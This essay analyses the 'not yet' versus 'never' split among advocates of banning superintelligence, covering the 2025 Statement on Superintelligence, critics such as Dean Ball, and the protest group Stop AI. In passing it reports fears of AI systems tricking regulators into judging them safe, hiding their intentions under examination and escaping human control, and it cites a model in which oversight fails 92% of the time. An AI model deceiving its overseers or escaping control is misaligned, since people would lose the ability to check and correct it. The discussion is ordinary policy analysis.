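# "Not yet" versus "never": the split among advocates of banning superintelligence

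## What the two camps agree on and where they part

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but several leading AI companies are trying to. A movement of scientists, religious leaders, campaigners and politicians wants governments to ban the attempt. Its members disagree about whether the ban should ever end. The "not yet" camp wants it to last until researchers can make the technology safe and the public agrees to have it. The "never" camp believes humans should not build superintelligence under any conditions they could bring about.

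The definition comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, an October 2025 call for a ban with two conditions for lifting it. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. Other proposals define superintelligence differently. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, defines it as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill in the US Congress, sets a much lower threshold and includes any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks.

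Nearly everyone who wants superintelligence banned would keep tool AI, which does specific tasks under human direction. In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025), who directs the Future of Life Institute, uses "tool" a little more broadly. He would let a tool contain general AI (AI able to do most kinds of intellectual work) of roughly human competence, provided that people have guaranteed control over it. He argues that the danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and high intelligence, so a system that lacks any one of them can be very capable and still be a tool.

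An AI is aligned if it reliably pursues what its makers or users intend. A separate question, important to this dispute, is whose intentions it pursues. Aguirre describes a spectrum from an AI loyal to its individual user to one that acts for humanity as a whole and might refuse its user's orders. Even if engineers fully succeeded in building the loyal kind, most people could end up worse off, depending on who gives the orders.

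Experts think superintelligence may arrive as soon as 2027, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’*. When OpenAI released its Astra model in September 2026, the company's president said it could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). By early December, the latest frontier model was GPT-6.2 Astra, as Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #197*. One reason for such short forecasts is recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, which then does the same. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, finds it "hard to imagine" that humanity could keep control of that process without constraints, as quoted by Giella (2026) in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*.

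The two camps hardly differ on what to do this year. Both want governments to stop companies from building superintelligence, and neither thinks the companies should decide whether to build it. Few in either camp oppose AI itself. After the newsletter Transformer published *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* in November 2025, supporters of the campaign network PauseAI objected to the label "anti-AI", and Transformer added a clarification that not all of the groups oppose every form of AI.

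### Four demands that sound alike

People who want AI development halted have made four different demands since 2023, often in the same words. The demands differ in which event would end the halt.

A fixed-length pause ends on a set date. The best-known example is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published that March, which drew 31,810 signatures. Its signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and to include all key actors. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which independent auditors would oversee. If the labs did not act quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium, whose length the letter did not specify. A week later, the organisers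 explained in the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that they were not asking for a ban on all AI research or on the use of systems already on the market.

Hardly anyone wanted exactly the six-month pause that the letter proposed. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a blogger's account of a debate held later that year among people worried about AI, records that the organisers could not find one participant to defend a simple six-month pause, although many participants had signed the letter. Most people thought the labs needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. Chips would keep improving during a pause, so progress might resume with a jump (compute overhang). The most careful labs would also be the most likely to comply, and would lose ground to the others. The blogger called the letter a watered-down compromise that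 people signed to support one or another of the positions it lay between. A signature on this letter, or on a later joint text, shows that someone could accept the wording, but not much about what they would have written alone.

When the six months ran out, signatories were calling for regulation, as the title of the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) shows. A halt that lasts only until rules exist ends when a government acts, whether or not anyone has learned to control a superintelligence. David Manheim, a participant in the 2023 debate, proposed pausing only until governments had set up an agency to vet the most powerful models, roughly as the US Food and Drug Administration vets medicines. Similarly, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March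 2026, would stop anyone from building or upgrading an AI data center until Congress had passed laws that, among much else, required federal review of AI products before release, and until one of those laws expressly ended the moratorium.

A conditional prohibition has no end date, and governments may lift it only after named conditions are met. The 2025 Statement calls for a prohibition that lasts until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in. "Not yet" can therefore mean a very long time. The draft treaty, which shows how such a prohibition might work in practice, would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades.

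A permanent ban has no condition for lifting it. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed one for the United States, in a bill that would also pause advanced AI until a new regulator had written safety rules. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, uses "permanently ban" and "temporarily pause" in the same sentence, about two different classes of system. Axios described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. Within three and a half years, the most visible request had changed from a six-month pause to a permanent ban.

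Even a "permanent" ban can end, because a later legislature can repeal any statute. The practical difference is that under a conditional prohibition a company can point to the text and argue that the conditions now hold, but under a permanent ban it would have to persuade legislators to change their minds, with no agreed standard to appeal to.

Temporary measures can also last. Matthew Barnett, another participant in the 2023 debate, pointed to moratoria that were meant to be temporary but became permanent, including the ban on above-ground nuclear tests and various bans on genetic engineering. The 2023 letter lists human cloning and eugenics among the technologies on which society has "hit pause", though few people expect the pause on eugenics to end. Most participants in the debate nonetheless expected any halt to end eventually, because training methods and chips would keep improving until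 a laptop was enough to build a dangerous system. If they were right, even a law without an end date would only delay such systems, unless governments were prepared to restrict ordinary computers.

Readers can't tell these demands apart by their labels. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported the 2025 Statement under the heading of a "moratorium", and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a paper that models the rivalry between superpowers, also describes it as a moratorium. But Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026) quotes Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher who signed the Statement, as saying that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Careless labels have done harm. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Mowshowitz complains that opponents used the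 2023 letter for years to mock anyone who warned about advanced AI, by pretending that all such people must want an immediate pause.

### A question that sorts the advocates

Titles also mislead. Aguirre allows that people may eventually choose to build more powerful and independent systems, once they have the science and the institutions to do it safely, although the call in his title to "close the gates" to superintelligence sounds like "never". A better way to tell the camps apart is to ask each advocate whether they would still object if researchers had shown superintelligence to be safe and the public wanted it.

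An engineer whose only fear is that a superintelligence would escape human control belongs to the "not yet" camp, because good evidence that it would not escape would leave her with no objection. This is true even if she sets a very high standard for that evidence and expects to wait fifty years for it.

The other is a schoolteacher who worries about human purpose. He thinks that people live well by working things out, making things and being needed, and that a machine that did all of this better would turn them into spectators. Evidence of safety would not change his mind. If anything, he dreads a superintelligence that works perfectly, because nobody would ever have a reason to switch it off. If a referendum approved it, he would think the majority had made a mistake, though he would then have to explain why his view of a good life should bind them.

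Ask the engineer and the schoolteacher whether a company should go ahead today, and both say no.

An advocate might be willing to accept a safe superintelligence but certain that nobody will ever show one to be safe, and so want a permanent ban. She counts as "never", but her reasons are quite unlike those of someone who would reject even a safe superintelligence, and different evidence would change her mind. It therefore matters how an advocate reached "never" as well as whether they did.

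### Three routes to "never"

The schoolteacher holds that building superintelligence is wrong in itself. Because this view rests on values, no laboratory experiment bears on it, but it will persuade only people who share those values. Everyone else would have to give up whatever benefits superintelligence might have brought them, including cures for diseases. Aguirre replies that tool AI can deliver the benefits without the danger. If that is true, it helps the schoolteacher's case a good deal, but it is a claim about technology and could turn out to be false.

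An advocate can instead hold that the condition for lifting the ban can never be met, typically because people cannot predict or verify what a mind far beyond their own will do. This is a claim about the limits of science, and a discovery could overturn it. The answer also depends on how strict the condition is, so two people who agree on every technical point can land in different camps if only one of them demands certainty. Mowshowitz, who signed the 2025 Statement, does not think anyone can ever "prove" a superintelligence safe, and an advocate who required proof would conclude from this that the ban should never be lifted. Mowshowitz considers an acceptably low risk the realistic aim, as with most other things, and so belongs to the "not yet" camp.

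Someone could also accept that the condition might be met but trust nobody to judge when it has been. A company that stands to profit has a motive to announce success early, and so does a government that hopes to control the result. The AI may also corrupt the judgement, and some participants in the 2023 debate feared that systems would deliberately trick regulators into thinking them safe. Nora Belrose, who argued against any pause in that debate, predicted that the decision to lift one would become a culture-war issue almost divorced from the state of safety research. Belrose meant this as a reason not to start a pause, but someone who distrusts the judges could also see it as a reason never to end one. That position amounts to "never" only if humans could not create any institution that deserved their trust. Anyone who can describe a trustworthy institution holds a "not yet" position,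 because they are asking for better institutions first.

Advocates reach these conclusions on several grounds. Humanists argue that people should go on making their own work, culture and history, even if a machine would do it all better. Religious objectors hold that making a mind above the human one violates the dignity God gave people, or claims a role that belongs to God. The argument from power is that whoever commands a superintelligence could dominate everyone else. The argument from risk is that a superintelligence could escape control and disempower or kill humanity. Both camps cite risk, and it is the engineer's only reason. Humanist and religious objections mostly lead to the view that superintelligence is wrong in itself. The argument from power does not belong clearly to either camp. Aguirre counts it among the dangers that would remain even if engineers solved alignment, so proof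 that the machine obeys would not answer it, but a change in who controls the machine might.

The disagreement already affects what people think of safety research, even while the conditions for lifting a ban are far off. On the "not yet" view, somebody has to keep working on how to make superintelligence safe, or the ban becomes permanent through neglect, while people who say "never" think the same work helps bring superintelligence about. Outside critics also care about the difference, and they do not always prefer "not yet". The policy writer Dean Ball, in an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, said that he would have kept silent about a statement that "we shouldn't do this ever". He was troubled by the idea of a ban until someone proves safety, because he could not see how existing research could proceed under it.

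The two camps' proposals also carry different risks. Astral Codex Ten puts the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%, and the chance that a world without advanced AI ends in death or steep decline within a century at more than 50%, with engineered diseases as the most likely cause. On those figures, a short, well-designed halt is worthwhile but a permanent one is a disaster. These are one writer's guesses, and an advocate of "never" can reject the second. But the schoolteacher has to take a view on it to support a ban, while the engineer does not, because she expects the ban to end.

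## The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence: one sentence signed by both camps

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence* and invited anyone who agreed with it to sign. In one sentence, the signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", "not lifted before" two conditions are met. The first is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The second is "strong public buy-in". Above that sentence, the institute put a short paragraph of context that defines superintelligence and lists worries from economic obsolescence to human extinction.

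The early signatories had little else in common. They included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, two evangelical leaders and the singer Kate Bush. Ben Cumming, the institute's communications director, told the newsletter The Deep View that the statement was meant to show how many people in both parties were extremely concerned about where advanced AI was heading. Fewer people would probably have signed a longer or more exact text.

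More than 700 scientists, politicians and celebrities had signed by the launch, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). The public joined quickly. The total passed 15,000 the same day and had reached almost 65,000 by the end-of-month newsletter, the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. A list of open letters that the Future of Life Institute updated some time after 24 March 2026 shows 134,015. (The same list dates the Statement to September 2025, and the press release now carries a date in March 2026. Both are wrong about the launch.)

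### What each phrase rules in and out

The signatories want to prohibit "development", so a company would break the ban by building a superintelligence even if it never released one. They don't name an enforcer, a penalty or a country. They also give no test a company could use, halfway through training a model, to tell whether it had started to develop a superintelligence. Mowshowitz reads the sentence as covering any action with a substantial chance of being the immediate cause of superintelligence. He thinks a reasonable version of the ban would hardly affect AI development for the next few years if the sceptics were right that superintelligence was far off.

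The threshold for superintelligence is "essentially all" cognitive tasks in the context paragraph but only "most" in Hardin's press release. A system that surpassed everyone at three-quarters of cognitive tasks and failed at the rest would meet only the press release's definition. In a comment on Mowshowitz's post, one signatory wanted the ban to cover human-level general AI as well, because a developer could make such a system superhuman just by adding hardware. Another reader agreed but doubted that enough people would sign a statement that broad.

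"Broad" consensus is less than unanimity, so a handful of holdouts could not keep the ban in place alone. The Statement does not say who counts as a scientist or who would do the counting. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, spoke of independent scientists with no conflict of interest when he defended the Statement in November 2025 on a podcast, Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. That rule, which is not in the Statement, would exclude company researchers, many of whom know the systems best.

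"Will be done" is a stricter condition than "can be done". Suppose researchers found a way to control a superintelligence, but it was slow and expensive, and the leading companies were racing each other. Scientists might agree that somebody could build one safely but doubt that anybody would. In that case the Statement, read literally, would keep the ban in force. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) misses this distinction in its opening sentence, which describes a ban until the technology "can be deployed safely".

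"Controllably" adds a condition to "safely", because a superintelligence that looked after people well but that nobody could overrule might be safe without being controllable. The word doesn't specify who the controller should be, and that bothers at least one signatory. In *The perpetual technological cage*, this signatory supposes that companies solve alignment, and fears that the United States and China would then use their obedient superintelligences to stop every other country from building one. The signatory might accept some risk for a superintelligence that benefited everyone, and says only that "now is not the time". This is a "not yet" position with an extra condition, a global consensus, which the Statement includes only if "public" means the whole world's public.

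The Statement does not say which public it means or how much support counts as "strong", so the condition could prove too easy to meet or too hard. The institute's own poll at the launch covered only Americans. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who signed, recalls hearing people at the company say that they needed to "sell the public on AGI" so that the public would let them build it. If such a campaign worked, a company could claim to have met the condition. A sceptical reader of Mowshowitz had the opposite worry. He or she asked whether any technology from fire to the mobile phone had ever met both conditions, and suspected that they were an excuse to suppress AI more or less forever.

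### "Not before" and "until"

Both camps can sign because the phrase "not lifted before" sets conditions for lifting the ban without committing signatories to lift it once those conditions are met. Similarly, a man who says he won't sell his house before his children leave home hasn't promised to sell it afterward. The word "until" would have suggested that the ban should end when the conditions were met.

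The logic is easy to write down. Let L stand for "governments lift the ban", S for the scientific consensus and P for the public buy-in. The signatories ask for this:

L → (S and P)

That is, if governments lift the ban, both conditions must already hold. The conditions are necessary for lifting the ban, and the sentence leaves open whether they are sufficient. "Until", as people ordinarily use it, suggests the converse as well:

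(S and P) → L

The schoolteacher who thinks superintelligence is wrong in itself never wants the ban lifted. If it never is, the first formula is true whether or not researchers and the public are satisfied, so he can sign it without contradicting himself. He could not honestly sign the second, because it commits him to ending the ban once both groups are satisfied. The engineer who fears only loss of control can sign either, although she may not notice that the first doesn't guarantee the ban will end.

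Many people who see the schoolteacher's name on the list will misunderstand what he wants, even though he has said nothing false. When someone names two conditions, listeners usually assume that meeting them would be enough, since otherwise there seems little point in naming them.

The institute made that misunderstanding more likely. Hardin's press release quotes the Statement exactly, but its opening paragraph paraphrases it as a prohibition "until" the technology is reliably safe and controllable and has public buy-in. AFP then quoted the paraphrase as if it came from the open letter, under a headline about an "end" to the quest for superintelligence. Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025) described a pause until someone proves superintelligence safe and controllable. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*, described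 a ban until it is reliably safe and controllable. Neither article's first description mentioned public buy-in. That condition matters most to people whose objection is not about safety, because voters can withhold support for any reason.

### What the signatories said for themselves

Hardin's press release includes remarks from more than a dozen signatories. The table sorts seven of these signatories by whether they would still object to a safe superintelligence that the public wanted.

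| Signatory | In their words | Still object? |
|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell, AI researcher | "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures" | Apparently not |
| Yoshua Bengio, AI researcher | "To safely advance toward superintelligence", we must learn to design harmless systems | No |
| Jon Wolfsthal, former US security official | Nobody should unleash it unless they know it "cannot escape human control" | Apparently not |
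| Stephen Fry, actor | "a power that we could neither understand nor control" | He thinks the case impossible |
| Johnnie Moore, evangelical leader | "not only unacceptably dangerous and immoral, but also completely unnecessary" | Probably |
| Yuval Noah Harari, historian | It would likely break civilisation's "operating system" and is "completely unnecessary" | Too short to tell |
| Mary Robinson, former president of Ireland | Pursuing it threatens "the very foundations of our common humanity" | Too short to tell |

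Bengio is the clearest case of "not yet", since he treats superintelligence as the goal and asks how to reach it. He may still have to wait a long time, because he describes systems that would be incapable of harming people even if someone tried to misuse them. An AI that merely obeyed its owner would fail that standard. Russell denies that the Statement is a ban "in the usual sense", which suggests "not yet", but he is describing what the Statement asks for and might want more himself.

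Fry objects to superintelligence because people could not control it "by definition", though his phrase "a frontier too far" sounds like a matter of principle. On that definition, the statement's first condition can never be met, and "not lifted before" amounts to "never". If engineers ever showed him a superintelligence under control, he would have to give up either the definition or the objection.

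Moore lists immorality separately from danger, which suggests that he would still object if there were evidence of safety. But he is talking about machines "that nobody knows how to control", and he may mean only that it is immoral to build something so dangerous. The other evangelical leader, Walter Kim, objects to a race "without clear and morally informed parameters", so he would presumably accept a slower project that had them. A signatory's religion is therefore not a reliable guide to their camp.

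Harari and Moore both call superintelligence "completely unnecessary", but the phrase alone doesn't show whether they would ban it permanently. Someone can think superintelligence unnecessary without wanting to forbid it once it is safe. Harari's other claim, about civilisation's operating system, is a single sentence, too little to tell whether he means that an uncontrolled superintelligence would wreck human institutions or that even a well-behaved one would make them pointless.

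Mary-Anne Williams, a professor of innovation at the University of New South Wales, also signed, and wrote in The Conversation that the Statement was a global ban, not a temporary pause. Although this sounds like "never", "global ban" seems to describe how far the prohibition should reach, and she leaves its duration open. The superintelligence she argues against operates beyond human control "without aligning with human well-being", and she says that medical breakthroughs and personalised education do not require building an "uncontrollable" one. She would not have needed those qualifications if she also meant to reject a controllable superintelligence. Her *Putting the regulatory brakes on the AI superintelligence race* focuses on restraint and governance.

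Tegmark used both "not yet" and "never" arguments in one debate. Early on, he told Shapira's audience that if we could build superintelligence "safely in 20 years instead", we would be much better off sticking to controllable tools until then. In his closing statement, he said that once superintelligence exists, nobody will be able to earn any money, and people will live on handouts from a government or a technology executive. Safety research would not prevent that. He said he wanted a future in which people stay in charge and keep AI as a tool, and he gave no date after which they might stop.

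### Ball's objection: nobody can test what nobody may build

The best-known critic of the Statement is Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Marketing AI Institute's *AI Godfathers, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry Agree on One Thing* reports that his main question was how anyone could prove a superintelligence safe without first building it. If nobody may build one, that proof can never be produced, and a conditional ban becomes permanent. Any exception would require governments to license a special institution to build one. Those governments already control armies and police, and Ball called this arrangement "the worst possible way to build superintelligence".

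This helps explain Ball's odd remark, when the Statement launched, that a plain "we shouldn't do this ever" would not have troubled him. The remark surprised Kokotajlo, who had assumed the drafters added the condition as a concession to people like Ball. But a condition raises questions about who runs the tests and on what, whereas a bare "never" can pass as an expression of values. Mowshowitz doubts that Ball would have kept quiet about a bare "never".

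In the debate with Tegmark, Ball added that researchers cannot settle the matter by speculation and would have to build at least "big parts" of a superintelligence and study them in a constrained setting. Tegmark replied that other industries already carry this kind of burden. Under his scheme, a regulator he called an "FDA for AI" would list the harms society will not accept, and each company would have to persuade independent experts, with numbers, that its system would not cause them. He didn't think the law would need to define superintelligence.

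Tegmark's comparison to drug approval does not help his case, because a drug company makes its drug and gives it to volunteers before the regulator decides. Ball says this order is unavoidable for superintelligence, and the Statement forbids it. Nuclear reactors are a better match. Tegmark said that the law requires a company to calculate a meltdown risk of less than one in 10,000 years before it may start building. Engineers can do that because they understand reactors well, far better than anyone understands superintelligence.

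He did offer one calculation of the right sort. He and three MIT graduate students had modelled recursive scalable oversight, a plan in which people supervise a strong AI through a chain of weaker ones. Control still failed 92% of the time in their most optimistic scenario. So there can be some evidence about the safety of a system that does not exist. But for such a calculation to support the consensus that the Statement requires, the failure rate would have to be far lower and most scientists would have to trust the model.

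Ball's objection is strongest if the standard is proof. But scientists form a broad consensus about many things they cannot prove, and here they could draw on theory and on evidence from weaker systems and parts of stronger ones. It is hard to say whether this would ever be enough, because the most important question is how a system behaves once it is much more capable than anyone supervising it, and tests on weaker systems might not reveal that. Ball's point is about practical testing, so it is more modest than the group Stop AI's claim that safety is unprovable in principle.

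He also objected that aviation regulators ask manufacturers for specific statements about turbine blades and other components, not for proof that an aircraft won't crash, and he couldn't think of equivalent statements for a system that does everything. He expected a general regulator to drift from catastrophic risk to other concerns. He wouldn't worry if the Supreme Court had to vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, but he thought a panel of unions and other interest groups, asked whether a model might put people out of work, might block a useful one. Nathan Labenz, who signed the Statement and hosted *Superintelligence*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution that rebroadcast the debate, partly agreed. He dislikes the idea of an FDA for AI, although he might "hold my nose" and accept it, and he took Tegmark's reliance on the comparison as a sign that turning the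 petition into policy would be hard.

The scheme also changes what the signatories agreed to. Tegmark's regulator rejects a company that cannot make its case and tells it to "come back when you can". Once the company can, the regulator approves the system. This is the "until" reading, in which meeting the standard is enough to get permission, and the public has no chance to give or withhold its support. The schoolteacher could sign the Statement, but he would have good reason to oppose this version of it.

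### Barnett's objection: the ban outlasts its reasons

Matthew Barnett argued in 2023, two years before the Statement, that a pause on AI could easily become indefinite. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would delay advanced AI by more than ten years through legal restrictions with no fixed end. Governments might legislate such a ban openly, make the rules strict enough to have the same effect, or keep extending a temporary measure. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear energy after the Fukushima accident was supposed to last three months, but it became part of a plan to close every plant.

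Barnett expected officials to extend the pause by default. An AI might hide its intentions even under close examination, so officials would probably have no proof of safety when the pause was due to end, and the cautious choice would be to wait. A longer pause would then be harder to end, because the larger jump in capability that followed would frighten people more. Meanwhile, anyone who wanted the ban for another reason, such as protecting jobs, would defend it. But Barnett's own list of precedents includes two moratoriums that ended quickly, scientists' voluntary 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research and the 2014 moratorium on research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them.

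The Statement sets no expiry date, so the ban would continue until somebody showed that both conditions hold, and anyone who wanted to keep the ban would need to dispute only one. This should please "never" signatories, but "not yet" signatories have accepted a real chance that the ban will last long after they would have ended it.

*Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence*, by the pseudonymous Ishual and co-authors, was written for a separate statement aimed at AI safety researchers. It answers the objection "I wouldn't support a permanent ban" and the complaint that the statement has no mechanism for lifting one. Ishual and co-authors reply that legislators can repeal any ban, and they ask only for one about as hard to overturn as the bans on human cloning or on CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The ban would end after scientists and the public had changed their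 minds and somebody had won the argument for repeal. If nobody ever becomes confident enough to lift it, they think this shows the problem was too hard and the ban was right.

That last step depends on how bad it is to go without superintelligence. Someone who expects it to cure ageing or prevent some other catastrophe could reasonably accept less than full confidence. The co-authors concede that bans can outlast their justification, and give nuclear power and the US Food and Drug Administration as examples. They suggest in a footnote that a delay would have to be very long before avoiding it was worth even one extra percentage point of extinction risk. This is a respectable answer for someone in the "not yet" camp, but in giving it they concede most of Barnett's prediction and dispute only how much it matters.

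### A disagreement postponed

The remaining complaint is that the wording hides a disagreement the coalition will have to face later. DebateUS's *Debating Superintelligence*, a guide for student debaters, argues that neither condition can be cleanly met, so people will end up arguing about whether superintelligence is a good thing at all. The same argument would arise if both conditions were met. A "never" signatory would then have to admit that he still objected, and a company could cite the statement he had signed and accuse him of changing his demands.

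Ball predicted during the debate that many signatories had much vaguer worries than Tegmark's fear of losing control. Tegmark, who had talked to many of them, agreed that their reasons differed. Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, saw loss of control as a threat to national security. People "from Steve Bannon to Bernie Sanders" feared that workers would come to depend on handouts. Religious leaders thought that superintelligence would harm human dignity, and some asked why they should help atheists build a new god when they already believed in one. Evidence that people could control a superintelligence would address only Mullen's concern.

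Tegmark told Ball that the Statement's vagueness was "not a bug, but a feature", because a broad public demand creates the political will for experts to work out the details. On social media he had compared the Statement to the campaign against child labour, whose supporters were right to demand a ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour rules are far easier to implement. The comparison is a good defence of leaving "superintelligence" loosely defined, but it does little to justify leaving open whether the ban ends. Although the campaigners disagreed about where to draw the line, they were not waiting for child labour to become safe and popular.

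A more practical defence is that no single sentence can express everyone's full opinion. Nate Soares, who advocates halting AI development, signed the statement even though he would have written a different one. Ishual and co-authors point out that signatories remain free to publish their caveats elsewhere, and that if everyone insisted on their preferred wording, the result would be a set of precise statements with a few names on each. One of their readers went further and urged "not yet" researchers to ally themselves openly with people who want a permanent ban. This advice is sensible while the aim is to show that opposition exists, but it stops working when somebody has to draft a law, because the drafters must decide whether to include a condition for ending the ban. Sanders and Casar faced that decision eleven months after the launch and chose the word "permanently".

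## Stop AI and the argument that safety can never be proved

Stop AI is a small protest group in the San Francisco Bay Area that wants governments to permanently ban AI smarter than humans. The 2025 Statement let signatories avoid saying whether a ban should ever end, but Stop AI openly says it should not. Its main argument for a permanent ban depends only on the risk of extinction, so someone could accept it without thinking that a safe superintelligence would be bad.

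Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024. Both had belonged to PauseAI, which campaigns for a temporary pause and requires its volunteers to obey the law. They wanted to break the law peacefully, for instance by chaining themselves to OpenAI's doors. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US: "I kicked them out." Both sides describe a quarrel about tactics, and neither mentions how long a ban should last.

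### From blockades to City Hall

In October 2024 the founders planned to sit at OpenAI's gate, get arrested, and return after each release until a court held them for trial. They would then plead necessity, a defence for people who commit a crime in an emergency to prevent a greater harm. On 22 February 2025 members chained and padlocked the front doors of OpenAI's headquarters and sat in front of them. The police told them they could keep protesting if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk, but they refused, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*.

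That autumn the members elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, who thought that frightened people "just kind of shut down" and wanted to talk about more than extinction. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) reports that Kirchner walked out of a planning meeting in November, apparently frustrated by the milder message. He later returned to ask for the group's money, and hit Hall when he didn't get it. Stop AI expelled him and warned the police and the AI companies. On 21 November members found his home unlocked and empty. OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors that day because of a reported threat, according to WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, although Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat. Kirchner was still missing in April 2026.

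Reichstadter had gone too. Morgan writes that he left in August 2025 amid internal disputes, while Stop AI says it removed him. If Morgan has the month right, Reichstadter's 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic that September, which the press usually attributes to Stop AI, began after he left the group.

By April 2026 five people jointly led Stop AI. Members of the climate group Extinction Rebellion were mentoring the five leaders, who had added surveillance, autonomous weapons and job losses to their message. That month police arrested a man accused of trying to firebomb the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Stop AI said he had once asked on its forum whether talking about violence would get him banned, and had stopped posting when told it would.

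A San Francisco jury convicted one of the organisers, the retired teacher Wynd Kaufmyn, for the February 2025 blockade. IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity* (2026) reported that she began a seven-day jail term on 14 August 2026, apparently the first that anyone has served for an anti-AI protest. Stuart Russell testified as an expert witness at her trial, though he had described the 2025 Statement as "not a ban" in the usual sense and evidently did not share the group's "never" position.

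Even before the trial, Stop AI had begun to demonstrate outside City Hall, where it held its last public event of 2025. Kaufmyn thinks legislators must stop the companies. The group remains tiny, and about 20 people came to the press conference where she announced her sentence, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. Its written plan is to get 3.5% of Americans, or roughly 12 million people, protesting, a threshold it takes from a study of peaceful campaigns against governments. When a nationwide protest reached OpenAI's headquarters in October 2026, protesters demanded a freeze and more thoughtful regulation, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026).

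### How much Stop AI would ban

In an undated proposal, Stop AI says its target is artificial general intelligence, which it defines as AI more intelligent and economically productive than any one human in every domain. This definition is stricter than the usual one and close to that of superintelligence. The group expects such a system to quickly become one that vastly outperforms all of humanity.

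Stop AI's actual demands go much further. It wants governments to destroy every model as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and to forbid anyone to make another. It argues that such models can learn tasks nobody programmed them to do, which might include AI research, and that this could start recursive self-improvement. Governments would first outlaw any neural network that took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations to train, then lower the limit to 10<sup>12</sup> to stay ahead of more efficient training methods.

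The lower figure looks like a mistake. Stop AI equates it with one teraFLOP and compares it with the 80 teraFLOPs it attributes to Watson, the IBM computer that won *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Those figures are speeds, in operations per second, but the limit applies to the total number of operations used in training. An ordinary laptop can perform 10<sup>12</sup> operations in seconds. The limit would therefore ban almost every useful neural network, including those that read medical scans or predict the shapes of proteins, although Stop AI says it wants to leave room for such tools.

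Stop AI also wants a new federal agency to protect Americans from AI. The agency's members would need to have expert knowledge of the technology and not profit from it. "Most importantly", they would need to believe that a superintelligence cannot be controlled, because otherwise they would fail to keep the ban permanent.

### The argument

Stop AI (2025) put its case in a press release that July. Set out in steps, it runs:

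1. No experiment can show that a system smarter than all of humanity will stay safe forever.
2. If the system stopped being safe, it could cause human extinction, which nobody could undo.
3. Anyone who wants to build something that could cause extinction must first show that it is absolutely safe.
4. Therefore nobody should ever build it.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Most arguments from ignorance support only "not yet", since people may learn more. Stop AI gets to "never" by claiming that this particular ignorance is permanent. (Dean Ball starts from a similar thought, that nobody can prove a superintelligence safe without building one, and treats it as an objection to the ban.)

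An organiser gave a fuller version of the argument in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, a post from October 2024. The organiser argues that experiments can't prove a system safe before it exists, and that mathematics can't either, because nobody can soundly model how a machine that keeps modifying itself will affect the whole world over time. The post adds that engineers know complex systems eventually fail in ways nobody foresaw. If an AI that runs most of the economy persists for long enough, the organiser expects such failures to build up, and puts the long-run chance of extinction above 99%.

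The post also gives a reason the danger would not fade. An AI's hardware tolerates, and may need, temperatures and chemicals that kill people. Its parts and code would vary slightly as machines copied and rebuilt them, and the variants best at getting themselves maintained and reproduced would become more common. Over time, this natural selection would push the whole system towards conditions that suit machines, whatever goals its designers had given it. This could happen even to a system that started out perfectly aligned.

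The organiser's argument is weakest on copying. Engineers can make digital copies almost exact and have a machine reject any that differ, which leaves little variation for selection to act on. But a system that learns or redesigns itself is meant to change, and error correction won't prevent that. The argument is therefore much stronger against an AI that people allow to rebuild itself than against one they have frozen.

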